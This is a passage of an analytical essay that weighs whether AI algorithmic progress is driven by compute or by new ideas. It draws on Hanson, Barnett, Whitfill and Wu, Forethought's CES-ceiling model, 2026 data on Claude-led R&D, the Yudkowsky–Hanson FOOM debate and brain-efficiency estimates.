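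In an addendum he described a second way hardware can drive progress in algorithms. People may already know a better algorithm that isn't worth using on small machines because it has a high fixed overhead. Suppose one algorithm takes *n*² steps on a problem of size *n* and another takes 1,000*n*. The first is faster up to *n* = 1,000, but at *n* = 1,000,000 the second is a thousand times faster. As machines grow and people take on larger problems, they will switch to the second, and the switch will look like progress in algorithms even though nobody has discovered a new one.

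Only the first of these mechanisms makes compute a source of new ideas. LeCun's convolutional network fits the second better, because chips fast enough for it took more than twenty years to arrive.

Hanson also predicted that parallel algorithms would keep improving as before, while serial ones would slow down. His reason was that chips had largely stopped getting faster at doing one step after another but were still getting better at doing many steps at once. The largest change in language modelling since then fits this prediction, because developers replaced LSTMs with Transformers, which make better use of parallel chips in training. But that is a single case, and a proper test would compare the progress of many serial and parallel algorithms.

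Hanson expected progress in algorithms to slow by a comparable amount once parallel hardware slowed too. Nobody can check this yet. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that compute per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Hanson's last conclusion was that self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains, and most later research on his question has been about whether they could.

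In AI, whether the coincidence holds depends on how the growth of compute is measured. Genewein and colleagues put the gain from better methods at roughly threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.7 times as fast as the fall in the price of compute. It is much closer to the growth of the largest training runs, which is about fourfold a year because developers also spent more on hardware every year. The second comparison is fairer because Hanson's mechanism depends on how much compute researchers have. But money could be a common cause of both trends, since a growing budget pays for both chips and researchers.

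### The compute behind past innovations

If new ideas need a lot of compute, the projects that produced past ideas should have used a lot of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the compute of all the training runs described in the original paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some improvements need many chips at once but only for a short time.

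| Innovation | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (rescales numbers inside the network) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (spreads a training run over many chips) | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

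The inventors of the Transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. By Barnett's figures, that machine was less than a tenth as fast as a single H100, the Nvidia chip OpenAI was using by 2024. GPT-3's training run took nearly 8,000 times as much compute as all the experiments in the Transformer paper combined. A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a model to check whether the results were still good.

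Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

This is good evidence that a very valuable idea can be demonstrated with little compute. It is weaker evidence about the pace of ideas in general, because Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers chose to publish. He says that the failed attempts may have used a great deal of compute, and that confirming an innovation at large scale often takes much more than the first paper used. He also notes that researchers under a compute cap would have been more careful with their compute, so the published figures can also overstate what an innovation needs.

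His count also gives every innovation the same weight. The Transformer could have been developed under either cap, but the Chinchilla rule could not have been established in its published form, because training Chinchilla alone took more compute than training GPT-3. Researchers limited to small runs would have lost little without that rule, though. In the MIT reconstruction, those two changes accounted for most of the gain from 2012 to 2023, but Genewein and colleagues think the gains came largely from many incremental changes. If they are right, compute for experiments matters more, because finding a hundred small improvements takes many more trials than finding one large one.

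Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the median amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. This outpaced the fall in the price of compute, so research teams were spending more on experiments. The increase could mean that ideas were getting harder to test, or only that researchers use whatever machines they have. Compute for the largest training runs grew even faster, so the experiments behind published innovations were shrinking relative to those runs. If Barnett's trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, about three times what GPT-3 took to train.

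Comparing laboratories would test the claim about pace more directly. DeepSeek had much less compute than Meta, but Barnett found that 5 of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself. He warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so this proportion probably overstates DeepSeek's contribution. The example still shows that a laboratory with relatively little compute can add new methods.

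### What laboratories spend on experiments

The companies with the most compute use most of it for purposes other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI started from documents that investors saw in September 2024, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research "amortized" over several years. It assumed the research spending was spread over two years, for a total of $2 billion, and added this to the training figure because it didn't know how OpenAI had separated the two.

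Two Chinese companies later published similar accounts when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share spent on final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, against 9.6% for OpenAI. The two companies spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute in a year, a small fraction of OpenAI's budget. In all three cases the rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the money spent.

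The figures show that managers at these companies believe experiments are worth more than larger final runs, at least up to a point. They don't show how many of the experiments were meant to find new methods. Before a company commits $100 million to a training run, it tests its training recipe in smaller runs to avoid an expensive failure, and these tests may involve no new idea. Denain and Wu also expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. This was true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai.

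### Whether more researchers could replace compute

If a laboratory suddenly had ten times as many good researchers but no more chips, they might design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. Or they might spend much of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer which is more likely from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024.

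They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a company spends a growing share of its budget on the one that gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the company can't do much with one unless it also has the other.

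Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the same 27 yearly observations. In the first, researchers need compute, but not experiments of any particular size. The price of compute fell steeply compared with wages, companies shifted their spending towards it, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes. In the second model, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the models kept growing, but companies still shifted their spending towards compute, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

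The data behind both results are thin. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate for the same company and year implies that research and other development work used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect either value of σ if the true ratio was constant. But the second model measures the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, so the assumption gives every company the same number every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore couldn't observe what happens when that number changes, and they warn that the second model's estimate could be badly wrong.

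The first estimate isn't secure either. When they calculated the price of compute another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the difference matters for this question because the two values are on opposite sides of 1.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

The value of σ matters because it determines whether a fixed stock of chips limits how fast research can go. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a formula that economists use for factories:

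*Y* = (*aL*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*K*^*r*)^(1/*r*).

*Y* is the pace at which methods improve, *L* is research labour, *K* is compute and *a* is the weight on labour. The exponent *r*, which equals 1 − 1/σ, describes how well one input can replace the other. It is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. Hanson noted in 1998 that Moravec's argument lacked this kind of formula.

If *L* = 1 and *K* = 1 stand for present amounts, then *Y* = 1 is the present pace. With *a* = 0.5 and *r* = −0.2, raising labour 100-fold while *K* stays at 1 makes research about six times as fast, because 100^(−0.2) is 0.398, its average with 1 is 0.699, and 0.699^(−5) is about 6. Raising labour a million-fold makes research about 24 times as fast. As *L* keeps growing, *L*^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so the pace approaches but never exceeds 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the present pace.

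Doubling *K* doubles the ceiling. A laboratory close to the ceiling can therefore produce new methods faster only if it gets more compute, which is the strongest form of the view that compute sets the pace. If *r* is positive, there is no ceiling, because *L*^*r* grows without limit as *L* increases instead of shrinking. There is also no ceiling at *r* = 0, where the formula becomes *Y* = *L*^*a* *K*^(1−*a*).

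| Labour, with compute fixed | *r* = −0.4 | *r* = −0.2 | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The columns differ enormously at the bottom of the table but hardly at all in the first row. A laboratory that got ten times the labour with the same chips would speed up by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6 in all four cases. Even with good measurements of such a laboratory, it would be hard to tell whether there was a ceiling.

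People who expect a hard ceiling point out that researchers often can't tell whether a machine learning idea works until they try it, and that even the most efficient experiments need chips. Nobody had a good value of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI, in a post that Forethought answers, used 0.7, a value from American manufacturing. That corresponds to an *r* of about −0.4 and a ceiling of less than six times the present pace. Estimates of *r* from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

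Research capped at 32 times the present pace would still be extraordinarily fast, but a laboratory couldn't sustain that pace if each improvement made the next harder to find. It would need ever more research effort to avoid slowing down, and with fixed compute it couldn't get more. Whitfill and Wu show that under such a cap, progress can explode only if each improvement makes the next sufficiently easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

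Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically observed the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, but the argument requires extrapolating to changes of many factors of ten. The studies also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, whereas AI researchers could become more able as well as more numerous. The median guess among eight human AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. In the long run, people also find new ways to work with whatever they have most of. Forethought expects fast AI researchers to do this in days or weeks, although this assumes they wouldn't need many experiments.

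Better methods also reduce the compute an experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can object that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and that the compute these need does not fall as the largest models grow. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments that the world's AI compute can support has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply, yet methods have not improved more slowly.

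Barnett's figures give that reply some support, since published innovations came from experiments that were getting smaller relative to the frontier. But developers also used their new methods in ever larger runs during that decade. When a method's advantage grows with compute, larger runs alone raise the measured rate of progress, and small experiments can miss such a method altogether. Steady progress while compute was growing is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing.

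Forethought's own guess is that *r* lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would make little difference at first and become a serious limit only after research labour had grown by several factors of ten. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, once AI systems do the research, they could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Unlike the hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described in 2010, such a rise would require the software to keep improving without new machines to test it on.

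### Automated research in 2026

In 2026 AI systems began to provide a large and sudden increase in research labour, which nobody had been able to observe before. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

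The index measures the share of work that AI leads, and a laboratory can hand a quarter of its work to AI without finding new methods any faster. The percentages are also uncertain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that such measurements have no standard method and that an AI system was judging work done by AI. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come from rating errors alone.

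If research labour were the main limit, one would expect progress to accelerate. Epoch AI's capabilities index shows no clear sign of this. In September the frontier was still rising at about the same rate as it had since o1. But the test is early, because AI led a far smaller share of the work when developers were doing much of it for the models released by September. An acceleration that began in the summer might not yet be visible.

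A slow response could result from a shortage of human attention, even in a laboratory with spare compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. The company described this as a case of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the overall gain. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% as long as before.

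Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how much AI would have to help research for progress to speed up without more staff or compute. They measure AI ability in points on Epoch AI's index. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by about the same percentage. Multiplying efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. If one extra point of ability raises research effort by a fraction *x*, it therefore leads to about 6.5*x* further points. Progress accelerates if 6.5*x* is more than one, so *x* must be above about 15%.

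To estimate the actual value, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Reaching 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain.

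Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes the work of engineers, which is only part of what research needs. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they believe the effect of each point is growing. A second calculation also suggests that the loop was still too weak. If companies spend efficiently, the effect of a point on research equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that older studies put at 0.15 to 0.3. For the effect to reach 15%, that share would have to exceed half of the budget even with a factor of 0.3. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low.

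The conclusion depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold gain a year. With a tenfold gain, the best guess in Epoch AI's survey, and all else unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below their estimate of 9%. So their calculation doesn't rule out that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it gives no good reason to think so.

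The calculation also can't show how much of past progress in methods came from compute. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. When both inputs roughly triple, research effort roughly triples whether all the weight goes to staff, all to chips or half to each. The calculation therefore doesn't require knowing the weights, but for the same reason the data can't be used to estimate them.

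Compute is also growing in 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If methods improve faster this year, the cause could be either the AI systems doing research or the extra chips. Their effects are also becoming harder to separate, because these AI researchers run on chips themselves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory that automates its research has to divide its chips between the AI systems that think of experiments and the experiments themselves. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a method that makes AI twice as efficient to run doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can support, so without new hardware, research labour can grow only as fast as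 methods improve.

Cunningham and colleagues propose ways to separate the effects of research labour and compute. A company could randomly assign more research labour to some teams and more compute to others, then compare how much each group achieves. Because human researchers are expensive, it could vary the amount of AI labour instead. More cheaply, it could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

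## What the insight-limited view can still claim

Until a company runs experiments like these, one of the few checks on the two views is how well their supporters' predictions have turned out. In the 2023 post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn searched the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate for claims that events had since tested. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether the outcome would have been more surprising to a reader who believed Yudkowsky or to one who believed Hanson.

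### Scoring the debate

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will hand-coded knowledge such as Cyc work? | No | It looks promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation (a scanned brain run as a program)? | AI | Emulation, by a little | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems share what they have learned? | Hardly | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
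| Do better methods spread from one system to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Is a great deal of compute needed? | No | It matters a lot | Hanson |
| Can AI do without accumulated human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| How many insights are missing? | About ten, perhaps one or two | Thousands of small ones | Hanson, on one reading |

Overall, 1a3orn put Hanson slightly ahead, mainly because of compute. The compute used in large training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and the best results nearly always depended on that compute. One commenter correctly noted in Yudkowsky's defense that he had never denied that a working method improves with more compute. But Yudkowsky did deny that large amounts were necessary, and he guessed that a 2008 desktop could run a mind of human ability. Another commenter pointed out that people can now run language models on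 a laptop. 1a3orn replied that this doesn't support Yudkowsky's guess, because those models are much weaker than the best ones and can't keep learning.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has often argued with Yudkowsky about the pace of AI, disagreed with two of the scores. He thought Yudkowsky was right about sharing, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse surprisingly little. Other commenters added that averaging two networks' parameters works only if both networks started from the same point. Distillation is a better case for Hanson, since small models now learn a great deal from the outputs of larger ones. Christiano also sided with Hanson on human knowledge, which 1a3orn had left open, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people.

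Hanson's record on language looks worse than the table suggests. He predicted that AI systems would use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. He also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have proved the prediction wrong and made the second claim look doubtful.

For the last row, 1a3orn relied partly on a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes. But the later MIT reconstruction traced most of the gain in efficiency since 2012 to two changes. This supports Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few large insights, although those two changes produced large gains only because developers used so much compute.

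### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky had claimed a victory of his own six years before the review, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017, learned without any human games and became stronger than every earlier version. Yudkowsky drew three lessons from it. First, discarding centuries of human Go knowledge had made the program play better. Second, a single laboratory had pulled far ahead without buying specialised parts from a whole industry, which Hanson's picture had seemed to require. Third, computer Go had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, with no AI system improving itself.

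Hanson answered that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting procedures and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected broadly capable AI to do the same, so one more tool gave him little evidence about how close such AI was. He acknowledged that neither view was easy to disprove.

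Christiano tried to measure the size of the jump. DeepMind rated its best system about 3,200 Elo points above the leading program of 2012. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so the field had made sixteen years of ordinary progress in about five. He attributed at least two years of the lead to faster hardware during play and allowed for inflated ratings, but his best guess was still that DeepMind had arrived about ten years early. He thought this was possible because so few people had invested in Go before.

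The case is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than Yudkowsky suggested. He stressed that the program used only four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, but that was the hardware it played on. Training it took about half as much compute as training GPT-3 did three years later. A simpler design replaced human knowledge, but it needed an enormous amount of practice to do so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented on Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a very simple design with a lot of compute had beaten many specialised systems. Yudkowsky agreed that reality had gone further in his direction than he had argued, and said he was unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity" general systems needed. But he said he was also surprised by how fast they improved with more compute. He had expected rapid gains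 to require recursive self-improvement, but capabilities "started scaling a whole lot without self-improvement".

This concession removes one reason to think compute would be a side issue, but it doesn't affect his belief that someone who understood intelligence better would need much less compute.

### What researchers needed and what is possible

In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which 1a3orn quotes, Yudkowsky accepted that many recent results had come from spending huge amounts of compute, but he attributed this to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to a basic fact about computer science. He develops the point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he criticizes forecasters who predict the arrival of human-level AI from when computers will match the brain. He argues that the compute a task needs depends on the method, so forecasters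 can infer little from one method's requirements about those of a method nobody has invented.

Yudkowsky's logic is sound, because a record of successful projects can show only that the compute they used was enough. Its weakness is that hardly any result could count against it. However much compute the next system takes, he can say that wiser researchers would have needed less. Refuting him outright would require proving a lower bound, a theorem that no method can do a task in fewer than a certain number of steps. Such theorems exist for simple problems. For example, any method that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for intelligence.

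Failed searches provide weaker evidence against Yudkowsky. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an engineer argues that each year of smooth progress makes a hidden, vastly better design less likely, since researchers keep exploring the places where it could be. He compares this to video games, where programmers reached the limits of each new console within a few years, and no amount of skill will make a 1970s Atari run a modern game. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* adds that Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks and hired people trained in abstract mathematics instead. His programme produced no rival to the systems that relied on compute, but it was tiny, so its failure is weak evidence about what a larger effort might have found.

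Some evidence also supports Yudkowsky's side. A modern chess program on a 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, so later knowledge replaced hardware in chess. In language modelling, the compute needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of roughly three a year or faster. At a factor of three a year, a millionfold reduction takes about thirteen years. But researchers achieved these reductions while their compute was growing, and the largest ones appeared only in large runs.

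Yudkowsky added that cognitive limitations are "also facts and often stable ones". His position is therefore closer to the compute-paced view than it first appears. If human researchers can't find the methods that need less compute, then compute limits what they achieve, and forecasts based on compute will work well as long as people do the research. 1a3orn took Yudkowsky's support for banning very large chip clusters as a sign that he had partly accepted this.

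Evidence could better distinguish the two positions if much more capable AI systems took over the research. If they found methods that cut the compute needed for a given ability a thousandfold, using experiments no larger than before, that would be strong evidence that human limitations had been the obstacle. If they spent most of their time waiting for chips, Yudkowsky's explanation would look much less plausible, though he could still argue that these systems weren't clever enough.

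### The brain as proof of a better method

The human brain is concrete evidence for the insight-limited view, because it learns from far less text than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words by the age of twenty. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly ten thousand times as many. People also learn from sight, touch and action, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, no language model trained on 150 million words comes close to an educated adult.

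The brain's advantage in compute depends on how one counts. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, gives 10¹⁴ FLOP a second as a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI. At that rate, a mind would use 10²³ FLOP to reach adulthood, taken as 10⁹ seconds (about thirty-two years). That is a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. A commenter objected that a graphics chip reaches such speeds only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, while signals in the brain are sparse and scattered. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* allows for this and estimates the equivalent on today's chips at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

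Even the top of that range is below the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5, about 2 × 10²⁶. If these figures are roughly right, developers have already used more compute on one model than a brain uses growing up, and they lack the brain's way of learning. This is the best argument for the insight-limited view, though the comparison isn't quite fair, since a language model also learns far more facts than any person knows.

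An opponent can reply that evolution's long search gave the brain a head start. But evolution can't have passed on much finished knowledge, because the genome is too small. It has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, or 750 megabytes for the whole body, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. So the genome must specify mainly a layout, some instincts and a way of learning, and each child learns the rest within a lifetime. Whether to count evolution's search as compute depends on the question. It is irrelevant to the claim that an efficient learning method exists, just as the work of inventing the Transformer isn't counted in the compute used to train one.

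The claim that people could find the method without much compute depends heavily on how they search for it. Yudkowsky argued that evolution searches badly, while people search with insight. But *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* points out that evolution reached similar solutions in several distant lineages, and that human researchers have since arrived at much the same ones with neural networks. It concludes that no dramatically better approach remains to be found. This convergence also fits Byrnes's view that one fairly simple learning procedure in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, explains most of human intelligence, and that nobody has worked it out yet.

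Critics of Byrnes cite several recent alternatives to the Transformer that match it without clearly beating it. One critic concluded that most gains come from scale, regardless of the design. Another reader answered that these alternatives are all trained in similar ways, so they might share a limit that the brain doesn't have. The experiments so far don't distinguish between these explanations.

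Yudkowsky also argues from energy in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, the least energy that physics allows for a computation at body temperature. The engineer replies that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, so making it a million times more efficient would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he considers too little for reliable ordinary computing. The engineer may be right, but the point has little bearing on insight, because a machine that did the brain's operations on less power would be better hardware running the same method.

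AlphaZero doesn't support Yudkowsky's argument either, since it played far more games than any human expert could in a lifetime. Beating people at Go doesn't show that a machine learns more from each game than they do.

Cheaper compute might also lead people to the brain's method. One reader of Byrnes's work estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's worth, now costs about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years. Hundreds of groups could then test learning methods at the scale of a whole childhood, which nobody could do when Yudkowsky and Hanson first argued. A resulting breakthrough would be an insight, but its timing would depend a good deal on the price of chips.

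### Whether someone would have found it already

Christiano has argued against Yudkowsky for years that if a much better method existed and were worth billions, one might expect a company to have found it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes their dispute over chimpanzees and people. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. Yudkowsky infers that adding a missing ingredient can suddenly make ordinary growth have a much larger effect. He compares this to the Wright brothers, who did not succeed by building a bigger version of a failed aeroplane.

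Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements in those abilities could lie unused for millions of years. AI companies constantly select for useful abilities, and would adopt any simple change that made their product ten times better. Because of this argument, Astral Codex Ten gives the comparison with chimpanzees little weight.

But companies do miss things. Developers followed Kaplan's advice on model size for about two years, although correcting it brought a severalfold gain at the scale they were using. Byrnes points out more generally that a short answer can be hard to find. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has carried a million-dollar prize for decades, and for most of that time nobody could tell from the lack of a proof whether a proof would be long.

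Christiano appears to have become less confident of a gradual transition. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Astral Codex Ten reported his chance of a fast takeoff as about a third, but a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says he recently put the chance of a slow one at 40%. The comment is second-hand and gives no reasons. Even if it is accurate, it does not necessarily support the insight-limited view, because rapid growth in compute could cause a fast takeoff just as a new idea could.

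### LeCun and Sutskever on the limits of scaling

Two of the people most responsible for the success of neural networks now doubt that larger versions of today's systems will be enough. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, programs that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His doubts resemble Sutton's, since both want systems that learn from the world and not mainly from text.

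In talks from 2023, LeCun made an argument precise enough to test. He supposed that each token a model writes has some probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good, so the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. But longer chains of thought raise reasoning models' scores on mathematics. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, and these models often notice and correct their errors.

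LeCun's general forecast is harder to test, because a system can be built around a language model and still contain new ideas. Progress had not stalled by September 2026, when Epoch AI's index was still rising by 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games also count against the claim that such systems can't work out an unfamiliar environment. But these are small on-screen games, and they show very little about the physical world, which is LeCun's main concern.

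Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, took a more moderate position in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He granted that scaling up a hundredfold would make a difference but did not believe it would transform everything.

The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a rough check of Sutskever's claim about scaling alone. With unchanged methods, a hundredfold increase in compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln 100, or about 0.77. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 a year, so that gain would equal about seventeen months of recent progress. On these figures Sutskever is right, though the 0.168 comes from only three families of models.

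Sutskever also said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His criticism still holds for training, since a model may need thousands of times more text than a child before it can learn a new game quickly. Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which scores players against people, seems to count against his claim, but Astra achieved that score after training on a vast amount of material.

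The claim that scaling will stall "without new ideas" is hard to test, because both sides can cite a change such as reasoning models as support. It is useful only if its supporters say in advance which changes would count as new. Sutskever's version comes closest to doing this, because it concerns a hundredfold increase in what developers were already doing.

### Chips or papers in 2008

We can use the figures for past training runs to work through the thought experiment of sending either modern AI chips or the research papers back to 2008.

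The fastest computer of 2008, IBM's Roadrunner, did about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a petaflop/s-day of training would have taken it about a day.

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Time on Roadrunner |
|---|---|---|
| Every experiment in the Transformer paper | 0.46 | 11 hours |
| GPT-3 series, 1.3 billion parameters | 28 | 4 weeks |
| GPT-3 series, 6.7 billion parameters | 139 | 4½ months |
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 10 years |

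These times assume perfect efficiency, and Roadrunner was poorly suited to such work, so the actual times would have been several times longer. Even so, a university with a modest cluster could have reproduced the Transformer, and a government could have had a fairly capable language model by about 2010, once it had collected enough text. The commenter who proposed the experiment guessed that people given the recipe for a model with 6 billion parameters would have it working in under a year, which seems optimistic but not absurd.

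With enough money, someone could have trained GPT-3 itself in 2008. Training it cost about $5 million in 2020, and if compute per dollar rose 1.5-fold a year, the same training would have cost about 130 times as much in 2008, or $650 million. Some governments and companies could have afforded that. The papers would have given them a reason to spend the money, by reporting the results as well as the method.

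Researchers who received only the chips would have started with LeCun's convolutional networks and with LSTMs. Image recognition would have improved quickly once someone had labelled enough photographs. Progress on language would have been slower, because LSTMs make poor use of very large amounts of compute. The same commenter thought reaching GPT-3 would still have taken many years, since researchers spend most of their time thinking of experiments, programming them and interpreting the results. 1a3orn, who had scored the compute part of the debate for Hanson, agreed that the papers would probably be the more useful gift.

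A large system needs both ideas and hardware, so it can't arrive before the later of the two. Researchers in 2008 would have had to wait for hardware if they were given the papers, and for ideas if they were given the chips. In the actual history, the two waits were about equally long. The Transformer appeared in June 2017, and by that October DeepMind had used about half as much compute on AlphaGo Zero as GPT-3 later took. Researchers given either the papers or the chips would therefore still have waited about nine years for what was missing, unless having one also sped up the search for the other.

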